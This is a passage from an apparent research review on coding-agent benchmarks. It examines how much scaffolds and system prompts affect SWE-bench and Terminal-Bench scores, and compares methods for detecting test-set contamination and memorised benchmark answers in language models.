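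A smaller study, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with nearly identical system prompts, so the scaffolds differed mainly in their tools and control loop. Changing the scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, while changing the model within a scaffold changed it by 4 to 10 points. An 8-point difference is only four of the 50 tasks. The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly lower counts of solved tasks, which would make the largest difference between scaffolds 10 points.

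Vats and Golev's main finding is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose. That figure is doubtful because Goose's reported total works out at about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, which seems far too low if each turn resends the conversation so far. Vats and Golev accept that the scaffolds may count tokens differently. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens at list prices and found that the most expensive scaffold cost between 8% and 300% more than the cheapest on the hard tasks, depending on the model.

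### A hundred lines of code against a full product

The comparison with mini-SWE-agent is the most useful for judging whether elaborate scaffolds inflate scores. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven scaffolds and describes mini-SWE-agent as roughly 100 lines built around a single loop. Claude Code has 43 tools, plus systems for permissions, memory and helper agents.

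Liu and Han estimated that the system prompt and tool definitions come to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Most of Claude Code's total is probably tool definitions, since even the long version of its system prompt had fewer than 2,700 words. Moving a model from Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent therefore removes much more than the July prompt cut did.

Claude Opus 5.5 lost little when moved from Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent. On 391 of the easier tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. This 2-point difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, it is still useful to customers, because it means 29% fewer failures in Claude Code. On the 45 hard tasks, the model solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 37 in mini-SWE-agent.

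The gap between scaffolds seems to have been larger for earlier models. GPT-4o's scores in SWE-agent and Agentless were about 10 points apart, while the newer Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored only about 3 points higher in Claude Code than in a minimal scaffold on SWE Atlas. These comparisons only suggest a trend, because they use different tasks and pairs of scaffolds, and gaps tend to shrink as scores approach 100%.

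Liu and Han also ran Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from September 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced the prompt cut. The model solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in a release from about a year later. The scaffold changes between the two releases, probably including the cut, made no detectable difference to the score. This is weak evidence about the cut, because with 45 tasks Liu and Han would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time, and the old release also left the model's extended reasoning off by default.

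### Removing one component at a time

Comparisons of whole scaffolds can't show which parts matter. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built their own scaffold and varied three parts of it. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model and benchmark, they tried five ways of managing the conversation history at each of four context sizes, plus one version without planning and one with only the command line, for a total of 176 settings.

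The planning component prompts the model to write a plan, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and shows it the current plan at every turn. The table gives the success rates on SWE-bench Verified with a large context window.

| Model | Full scaffold | Without planning | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
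| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's score. Without planning, 69% of that model's runs ended before it edited a file, compared with 28% with planning. The two strongest models scored about the same either way, but planning cut their costs by about 30%, mainly because they did less redundant checking after an edit. An instruction to plan might therefore have raised scores a few years ago but only save money now. This is one way a long prompt could become unnecessary without having been tuned to a test.

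The results for the command line are less consistent. The largest Nemotron model did better with fewer tools, at about half the cost. Mistral Medium 3.5 did just as well as Nemotron with the full set of tools but lost 23 points without it, and a third of its command-line runs ended without editing any file. On Terminal-Bench, the same model scored 6.7 points higher with only the command line, although that difference could be due to chance.

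The smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that no longer existed, and two thirds of its command-line runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls. Fan and colleagues attribute the calls to habits from training. Not all small models fail this way. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved slightly more of the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code.

Managing the conversation history mattered most when the context window was small. At 32,000 tokens, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4% of SWE-bench tasks if the scaffold let the history overflow, and 51% to 58% if the scaffold shortened it. Across the four models, the average benefit fell from 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens to 2.7 points at 128,000.

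### Scaffolds that an agent rewrites

Another way to look for the source of a gain is to improve a scaffold automatically and then test its parts. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.4 and a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. After each round of Terminal-Bench 2, a second agent read the records of the runs and edited the scaffold. Ten rounds raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

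Lin and colleagues then added each new part to the original scaffold on its own. The memory file, which held 12 lessons from earlier runs, raised the score by 5.6 points. The new tools raised it by 3.3 points, and code that runs between the model's steps raised it by 2.2. The new system prompt, 79 lines of general working rules, lowered the score by 2.3 points.

That loss is two of the benchmark's 89 tasks and could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues also think the rules depended on the other new parts, so the prompt might have helped in the complete scaffold. The result is a useful example of a scaffold improving without help from its prompt, but it doesn't show that system prompts are generally useless.

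The larger concern is overfitting, because Lin and colleagues improved the scaffold on the same 89 tasks that they used to score it. They point out that it also helped other models, by up to 10.1 points, but those models attempted the same tasks, so lessons specific to those tasks would have helped them too. On SWE-bench Verified, a different benchmark, the improved scaffold scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500.

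Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, repeated the procedure with separate sets of Terminal-Bench tasks for improving the scaffold (45 tasks), choosing the best version (10) and testing it (34). Averaged over three models, the score on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the scaffold was changed.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overfitting, but their data don't support so strong a claim. When they improved and tested the scaffold on the same tasks, the average gain was only 2.1 points. A test with 34 tasks can't reliably distinguish a gain of 2 points from no gain. They also ran fewer rounds than Lin and colleagues and disabled a step that collected ideas from public scaffolds. Still, the experiment gives no sign that the improvements carried over to new tasks.

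Extra attempts helped more than a redesigned scaffold. When each model made five attempts and picked the one it judged best, without seeing the tests, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Two published scores can therefore differ by several points because one company allowed more attempts, even if the prompts and tools are identical.

### When the scaffold still matters

Terminal-Bench provides the clearest evidence that the scaffold can have a large effect on scores. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% in OpenCode, 62.9% in Terminus-2 and 71.9% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, a spread of nearly 25 points. Vats and Golev cite a smaller difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another.

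But the bare scaffold that Lin and colleagues started from scored 69.7%, above two of the three human-designed ones and close to Codex. So the spread suggests that a scaffold badly suited to the model or the benchmark can lose 25 points, but it doesn't show that elaborate engineering adds that many.

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks. Liu and Han traced this loss to OpenCode's limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached that limit, the run often ended. This happened in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code prompts the model to continue instead. Liu and Han also cite an extreme case from another study, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

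The computer that runs the scaffold also affects scores. Anthropic found a 6-point hardware effect on Terminal-Bench, and researchers who compare scaffolds on different machines could easily mistake such an effect for a difference in scaffold design.

Scaffolds seem to help more outside Python, the only language in the original SWE-bench. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, used an agent to improve a scaffold separately for eight programming languages and three models, then tested each version on 50 held-out tasks. For most combinations of language and model, the improved scaffold did better than the bare starting one. Python gained almost nothing with any model, because the models already avoided most of the mistakes the new instructions were meant to prevent. One such mistake was submitting code that didn't compile, which was common in C++.

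Another of their instructions was never to modify test files. An agent's edits to a test file can conflict with the grader's hidden tests and make the agent fail even though it fixed the bug. The instruction raises the score, but adding or updating tests is often good practice in real projects. Held-out tasks with the same kind of grader wouldn't show that the score was inflated, because the instruction would help there too.

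Some benchmarks need an instruction to keep the agent working. *AutoLab* (2026) gave agents working programs and asked them to make the programs run faster. Models in mini-SWE-agent tended to submit too early, so *AutoLab* added a system prompt that told the model to be "an aggressive performance-engineering agent" and discouraged it from stopping. The prompt may have given a fairer picture of what the models could do on long tasks, but it was also written for that benchmark.

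The largest gains came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could write its own tools, instructions and notes as it played. The games also give detailed feedback and leave a lot of room for improvement, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the gain.

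### Scaffold tuning and contamination

For strong models on SWE-bench, these experiments nearly rule out a tuned scaffold as the main source of high scores. Opus 5.5 lost at most about 2 points when it ran in mini-SWE-agent instead of Claude Code. If Claude Code's prompt and tools had been adding 20 points to its score, it should have lost most of them.

Changing the scaffold can also reveal whether a model's weights are overfit to the scaffold used in training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Opus 5.5 shows no comparable dependence on Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the other three.

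Like the prompt cut, these experiments don't rule out contamination, because a memorised fix stays in the model's weights whichever scaffold it uses. Dan and colleagues make a similar point about their benchmark, where blocking the internet stops agents from looking up the fixes, but a model may still have memorised them in training.

Comparing scaffolds also misses any tuning they share. Mini-SWE-agent isn't a completely neutral baseline, since some of its developers also created SWE-bench, and in Liu and Han's runs it added about 2,900 characters of fixed instructions to each task. If every scaffold contained the same advice for passing hidden tests, swapping scaffolds wouldn't show how much that advice affected scores.

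Memorisation could make the scaffold effect smaller. Good search tools help an agent find the right file in a large repository, but a model that has memorised which file the original fix changed benefits less from them. Contamination might therefore partly explain why scaffolds score similarly on SWE-bench Verified. If so, the gap between scaffolds should be wider on equally hard new tasks.

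## Detecting test material from training text and model probabilities

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for a benchmark. Outsiders rarely have that data, so researchers have also developed methods for finding signs of training on the benchmark in the probabilities a model assigns to text. These methods require less access, but their results are harder to interpret.

### Searching the training data

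The usual search looks for n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. A program cuts each benchmark item into overlapping n-grams and looks them up in the training text. One common measure is the share of an item's n-grams that occur there:

$$\text{overlap}(x) = \frac{|G_n(x) \cap G_n(D)|}{|G_n(x)|}$$

Here $G_n(x)$ is the set of n-grams in item $x$, and $G_n(D)$ is the set in the training data $D$. Developers choose $n$ and the threshold by convention. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Requiring only a short match flags stock phrases, while requiring a long one misses lightly edited copies.

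Mehta and Chen (2026) ran a careful search of this kind in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They work at Surge, Heiner's company, and trained an NVIDIA model on Surge's own programming tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2 rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. No task in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro V2, DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench 2.1 shared a 13-word run with the training text, or more than 6.6% of its 8-word runs. To test the search, they planted 28 training passages in benchmark items, and it found all 28.

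This is good evidence that the 5.2-point gain did not come from copied test text. But Mehta and Chen searched only the data they had added, so copied test text in NVIDIA's earlier training data could still have raised the starting score of 86.9%. Their training tasks also had the same format as SWE-bench, and an n-gram search can't measure how much practice with a format helps.

Developers who search their own training data tend to find very low rates of contamination. These rates can be misleading, because the share of the test that leaked matters more for judging a score than the share of the training data that was affected. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a search of all their training data for text from 208 benchmarks. In the worst dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched, but cleaning the data for the 18 benchmarks in the report still required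 removing 88,625 documents. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports removing only about 0.09% of its post-training data (the data used after the initial training on general text), but the removed samples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions it checked.

A benchmark can also influence training without being in the training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of open models, found that a training configuration for NVIDIA's Nemotron models used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, to measure progress during training. The developers also reported LiveCodeBench-style scores. If they kept the version of the model that did best on those problems, the reported scores could be inflated, and a search of the training text would not reveal it.

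### Reworded problems and canary strings

Yang and colleagues showed that a reworded problem can easily get past an n-gram search. They had a strong language model rewrite each test problem, ran the search on the new version, and had the model rewrite it again if the search still found a match. In one maths problem, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". The full versions share no run longer than four words, but a model that has learned the answer to one can also answer the other.

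They did the same with HumanEval, an early OpenAI benchmark of short Python programs, by changing names and coding style. Training on the reworded problems raised the score of CodeLlama 13B, an open model, from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. Even training on versions translated into C raised the score to 48.2%. They deliberately trained the model on the whole test, so the 45-point gain is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a web page in the training data that happens to contain test problems.

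Reworded problems can also enter training data by accident. Yang and colleagues found versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated. The search can also produce false matches. It matched two different algebra questions because both offered the same four combinations of "True" and "False" as answers.

Their remedy was to find training texts similar in meaning to a test problem and have a language model judge whether each was a version of it. NVIDIA now combines this approach with an n-gram search, and tested the combination on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from Terminal-Bench and a science benchmark, including paraphrases and translations. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench items and wrongly flagged only one of a roughly equal number of unrelated texts.

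Better matching can't keep SWE-bench's answers out of training data. The fix for django-11099 is in every later release of Django, where a search for the text of Grosse's bug report would not find it. To exclude the fix, a lab would have to leave out all those releases, which it is unlikely to do if it wants to build a good programming model.

A canary string is a long random identifier that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. Finding the string in training data is strong evidence that the data contains a benchmark file or something copied from one. Its absence is weaker evidence that the data contains no benchmark material, because someone may have copied a question without the string. Mehta and Chen did not find Terminal-Bench's canary in any of their training prompts. The bug reports used in SWE-bench never had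 a canary, since ordinary users wrote them before the benchmark existed.

### Min-K% Prob and the problem of dates

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. Researchers use this to work out whether a text was in the training set, a task called membership inference.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a test called Min-K% Prob. It assumes that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The score is the average log-probability of the text's least likely tokens:

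$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $M$ is the set of the $k\%$ of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and Shi and colleagues use $k = 20$. In a text of ten tokens, $M$ contains two. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is about −3.9. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, it is about −1.4, which is more typical of a text the model has seen.

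Text can score high because it is predictable, as a lot of code is, so a high score doesn't prove that the text was in the training data. The method also has no threshold that guarantees a known error rate.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which the models had probably seen, and 394 about events from 2023 onwards, which they could not have seen. The average AUC was 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 0.5.

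But the two sets of pages also differed in age. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia pages from after 2023 with older pages that had been held out of training. The model had seen neither set, but Min-K% Prob still separated them, so the method was detecting the age of the text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that a threshold set with newer texts tests for a shift in time rather than membership. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguished seen texts from unseen ones without using the model, by relying on clues such as dates.

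Someone could easily make the same mistake with SWE-bench by comparing its bug reports with reports from 2026, which describe newer versions of the software. A model could assign higher probability to the older reports because its training data covered the older software well, even if that data didn't include the reports themselves.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer way to evaluate these tests. It uses open models released with their training data and with copies saved partway through training. Each copy was trained on the texts used before it was saved but not on those used afterwards, and both sets come from the same mix. This method can show whether a test works, but it can't be used on a model whose training data is secret. Newer scores, such as Min-K%++ and the one in *Gap-K%* (2026), use different formulas but still need token probabilities.

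### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of dates by testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's examples in their published order than in other orders. Creators usually publish a benchmark as a file with its examples in a fixed order. If that order has no meaning, a model that never saw the file should not consistently assign it a higher probability, but a model that trained on the file may have learned which example follows which.

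The tester joins all the examples into one long text in the published order and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The tester then does the same for $m$ random shuffles and counts how many of them, $b$, score higher than the published order. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, $b = 0$ and $p = 1/100$. For a model that was not trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first by chance 1% of the time. A tester who reports contamination only when $p$ is 0.05 or less will therefore wrongly flag at most 5% of clean models, a guarantee that Min-K% Prob does not offer.

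The guarantee covers a single test, so someone who runs 40 tests on clean models at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms. Correcting for this requires smaller p-values, and 99 shuffles can't produce one below 1/100. Oren and colleagues therefore also use a version that cuts the file into about 50 pieces, shuffles the examples within each piece, and checks whether, across the pieces, the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to the average shuffle. This can give far smaller p-values with no more computation.

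They measured the test's sensitivity by training a small model on Wikipedia text with ten benchmark files mixed in. The test detected every file that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, it became reliable when a file appeared about four times. They then applied the test to five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The smallest p-value, 0.001 for one model on a science quiz, was borderline given the number of tests they ran.

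The test fails if a developer splits a benchmark into separate examples and shuffles them among other training data. The model can then memorise every answer without assigning a higher probability to the published order than to any other. This is a serious weakness for SWE-bench, because a model is likely to be trained on its bug reports and fixes from separate GitHub pages rather than from the benchmark file.

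False alarms are also possible if the published order is meaningful. A model might assign a higher probability to tasks sorted by project and issue number even if the file was not in its training data. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's files had a meaningful order, and they urge benchmark creators to shuffle their examples before publishing.

### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a test called CoDeC that doesn't depend on order. The tester measures the average log-probability of an item's tokens, then puts one or more other items from the same dataset in front of it and measures again. The change for item $x$ is

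$$\Delta(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{other items}) - \log p(x)$$

and the contamination score is the share of the $N$ items for which the log-probability falls:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

The extra examples usually help with an unfamiliar dataset because they show the model the format and style. A model that has trained on the dataset has already learned the format, and the examples can interfere with its recall of the exact text.

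CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, against 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. The unseen datasets were newer, though, and often of a different kind, which may have inflated this result. In a better check, four models were each trained on chosen datasets, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time. Differences between datasets can't explain this rise, because each dataset was compared with itself before and after training.

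Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign, but they recommend comparing several models on the same data because unseen datasets can score as high as 60%. Even a very high score doesn't prove that the test was in the training data. After a model was trained on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore can't distinguish training on leaked answers from training on very similar material. This may be an advantage for judging overfitting, since either can inflate a benchmark score.

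*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the format matters to CoDeC. On GSM8K, it reports CoDeC scores of 28.2% for Qwen3-4B and 78.1% for Falcon3-3B, against 1.3% for an older model whose training data predates the benchmark. On a variant that kept the word problems but redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, every model scored 0%, including Falcon3-3B. The extra examples probably helped because they showed the models the new rules, not because the word problems were unfamiliar, so a low CoDeC score doesn't prove that a dataset is clean either.

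### Contamination and reinforcement learning

Test problems can also enter during reinforcement learning. NVIDIA removed 5,878 samples from the data it used at this stage.

Min-K% Prob is poorly suited to finding such problems. Ordinary training raises the probability of the exact text in the data, but reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever the model wrote to earn a reward, which a tester doesn't know. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models on some problems from four maths and logic sets and held out others. When they applied Min-K% Prob to the models' answers, its average AUC was 0.49 for one model and 0.42 for the other, no better than guessing.

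Their own test, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem, then shows it the solution and tells it to find a different one. For each token of both answers, the tester calculates the entropy, which is high when the model was undecided between several tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If the entropy rises and falls similarly in both answers, the model has probably followed a path that earned rewards in training. The average AUCs were 0.70 and 0.64, so detection is better than guessing but far too unreliable to show that a lab trained on any particular problem.

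Reinforcement learning can also hide contamination that happened earlier in training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. A simple test based on average token probabilities then separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.75. After a short run of reinforcement learning on clean problems, the AUC fell to 0.61, and a longer run brought it close to 0.5.

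Much of the inflation remained after the short reinforcement learning run. The contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through the same stages without the test questions. The gap had been 8.8 points before the run. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of evidence to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single update can change the model. When they switched clipping off, the AUC fell by only about 0.02. A lab that uses clipping only to keep training stable could therefore hide contamination unintentionally.

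The researchers also trained finished reasoning models on half the questions as a last step. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all the detectors performed close to random guessing. The model had also become more confident on the other half of the questions, so comparing the halves revealed little about which questions it had been trained on.

These experiments used maths, science and logic problems, and a coding agent's long runs may leave different traces. Even so, given their results, a probability test that finds no contamination is weak evidence that a heavily trained reasoning model was not trained on test material.

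### Who can test a closed model

The company that built a closed commercial model can run all of these tests. Outsiders usually have only an API, a service that takes text and returns the model's reply. Song (2026) notes in *Cross-Context Verification* that methods based on log-probabilities can't be used on most models available only through an API.

Some APIs return probabilities, but often only for the few most likely tokens at each position. Min-K% Prob needs the probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, which these APIs usually omit. The ordering test and CoDeC need the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Self-Critique needs much less, and Tao and colleagues found it worked almost as well with only the top three probabilities. To use it, an outsider would still need the model's full reasoning, which a company may hide.

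| Test | Access it needs | Who can run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram or canary search | Training data | The developer, or an auditor it lets in |
| Min-K% Prob, ordering test, CoDeC | Probability of every token in a supplied text | The developer, and outsiders only if the API provides this |
| Self-Critique | Likeliest tokens at each step of the model's own answer | Outsiders, if the API shows these and the full answer |
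| N-gram coverage | Generated text only | Anyone with API access |

The last test in the table, from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), measures how many word sequences the model's output shares with a suspected text, so it is similar to prompting a model to reproduce benchmark answers. According to the paper, some of its own test data has the problem of dates.

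A company could let outsiders run the ordering test without sharing its training data. The tester needs only the total log-probability of the text in each ordering, not the probabilities of individual tokens.

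## Testing whether a model recalls benchmark answers

Outsiders can't run most probability-based tests on closed models, but anyone can ask a model about a benchmark task and compare the reply with the real answer. A matching reply can support three claims that are easy to confuse.

A model tested on Grosse's report about usernames may have trained on the report or on Django's fix (contamination). It may be able to reproduce the fix when prompted (memorisation), and that memory may have let it pass a task it would otherwise have failed. Its score is too high only in the last case. Reciting a distinctive text is good evidence that a model trained on it, but a model may recite a fix it could easily have worked out without having seen it.

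### Questioning a model over 15 turns

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get the target model to produce details that GPT-5 had not already disclosed. It could change its strategy after each reply, rewrite the target's system prompt, or write the start of an answer for the target to continue.

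After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information the tested model had revealed and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 might have revealed the answer itself, so a second judge checked every case rated "strong" for leaks. Staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

The clearest example is Gemini's answer on django-11099, the username task. GPT-5's prompt gave only the task's ID and requested the full description and the patch. Gemini named the right file, both validators and the right line numbers, and changed `$` to `\Z`. Its description only paraphrased Grosse's report, and it replaced the regex Grosse had suggested, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, with the one Django merged, `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. Gemini had therefore probably memorized the fix. Its training data almost certainly included something linking the number 11099 to this change, such as the pull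 request or a copy of the benchmark.

The other two published examples are weaker. In django-11451, Django should skip a database query when someone logs in without a username. Given the ID and part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 recalled the new condition word for word, and OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch. But GPT-5.2 put the condition at the top of the function, before the step that looks for the username under another name. Its version could lock people out of sites where they log in with an email address.

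On astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment and the four lines below it. The gold patch deletes exactly those lines, so Opus recalled the old code, which any agent attempting the task can read in the repository. This is good evidence that Opus was trained on Astropy's code, but not that it could recall the fix.

OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce a gold patch or details of the problem statement for certain tasks, but it doesn't say how many tasks. It also doesn't report trying the same questions on tasks newer than the models, where any apparent recall would have to be a guess or a leak from GPT-5. SWE-bench Pro is the closest thing to a control. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch. The judges therefore don't flag strong contamination on every benchmark, although Pro's longer patches are also harder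 to recite.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic an issue and the name of its repository, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a file changed by the gold patch.

On SWE-bench Verified, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time, in repositories averaging 764 Python files. An experienced Django programmer might also guess that Grosse's bug was in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, so the result means little without a comparison. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's charts.

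| Source of the issues | Issues | Correct file | Correct file when the issue mentions no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The paper's abstract puts the best result outside the benchmark's repositories at 53%, though its chart shows 56% for Claude Opus 4.

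On average, the models did about equally well on newer issues from the benchmark's twelve repositories and on issues from elsewhere, which suggests that familiarity with the repositories doesn't explain the gap. Liang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models are also biased towards those repositories. Their text gives 50–68% for the newer issues, which would support this, but their chart shows 43–59%. The higher range is also impossible given their other results, because a model that matched the best score on issues without a path and got all the others right would reach only 63% overall.

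The gap is therefore between the benchmark's issues and newer ones. Contamination could explain it, but so could the age of the code, because projects move and add files, and a model may have seen many more copies of Django's older code than of its recent code. A better control would be issues from the same projects and years that never entered the benchmark. SWE-bench discarded most of the pull requests it collected, often for lack of suitable tests, but any issues linked to them could still be used here because naming a file doesn't require tests.

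File names also carry a lot of information on their own. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The model found the right file for 62% of issues when given the real paths and 42% when aliases replaced them. Some of that loss may reflect memory, but a name like `validators.py` would help even a model that had never seen the repository.

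Knowing in advance which file to change could be a large advantage. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), over 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changing only one file, and GPT-5 opened just one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. But a well-chosen search can lead straight to the right file too.

In a more demanding test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes, then gave models the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file and asked them to write the functions again. The score was the share of five-token runs in the model's code that also occur in the gold patch's version of the functions. Claude Opus 4 scored 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on other repositories.

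They also compared the output with the buggy version of each function. On Verified, Opus 4's code overlapped 6.2 percentage points more with the fixed version than with the buggy one. On the newer issues, most models' code was closer to the buggy version. This comparison is better evidence of remembered fixes than file naming, because general familiarity with a project should raise both overlaps. But a model that works out the fix itself will also write code closer to the fixed version, and models may work out fewer fixes on the newer issues if those are harder.

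In the paper's last test, models saw only the code just before each change and had to continue it. Opus 4 exactly reproduced at least one changed block in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. The paper gives no comparison with newer code, so it's hard to say how many of these were short changes a model could guess.

### Gradual hints and repeated sessions

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts questioned the model. They split each issue into small pieces, ordered from broad to specific. The model first received the task's ID and a few pieces. After each reply, an expert looked for task-specific content that the prompt had not contained, then either revealed another piece or asked for more detail.

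For every model they tested, the experts found signs of recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch or its tests. The 65% includes tasks where the model named an affected file or described the logic of the fix, which a good programmer can often do after reading half an issue. The 18% is harder to explain by inference, and it gives a rough estimate of how common strong recall is, which OpenAI's examples don't provide. But Chen and colleagues don't report asking the same questions about newer tasks, so we don't know how often the models were just guessing correctly.

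Song's Cross-Context Verification looks at whether a model gives the same answer every time. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each, in separate sessions with no shared history. Song reasoned that a memorised patch should come back unchanged, while real problem-solving should vary. The contamination score is

$$CS = 0.5\,\bar{g} + 0.3\,(1 - d) + 0.2\,(1 - \sigma_g)$$

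Here $\bar{g}$ is the patches' average similarity to the gold patch, $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of that similarity, and $d$ measures how much the five patches differ from one another. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

On django-11099, all five patches were identical and their similarity to the gold patch was 0.911, which gives a score of 0.956 (0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 + 0.2). On astropy-13236, Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches and scored 0.509. Song therefore reclassified that task as genuine reasoning, although the earlier Opus 4.5 had quoted code from it. These results are compatible because Opus 4.5 had recalled the old code, not a solution.

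Song reports that all three contaminated tasks scored higher than all six clean ones. But the final groups depend partly on the test's own results. One of the three tasks initially suspected of contamination moved to the clean group, and another task replaced it.

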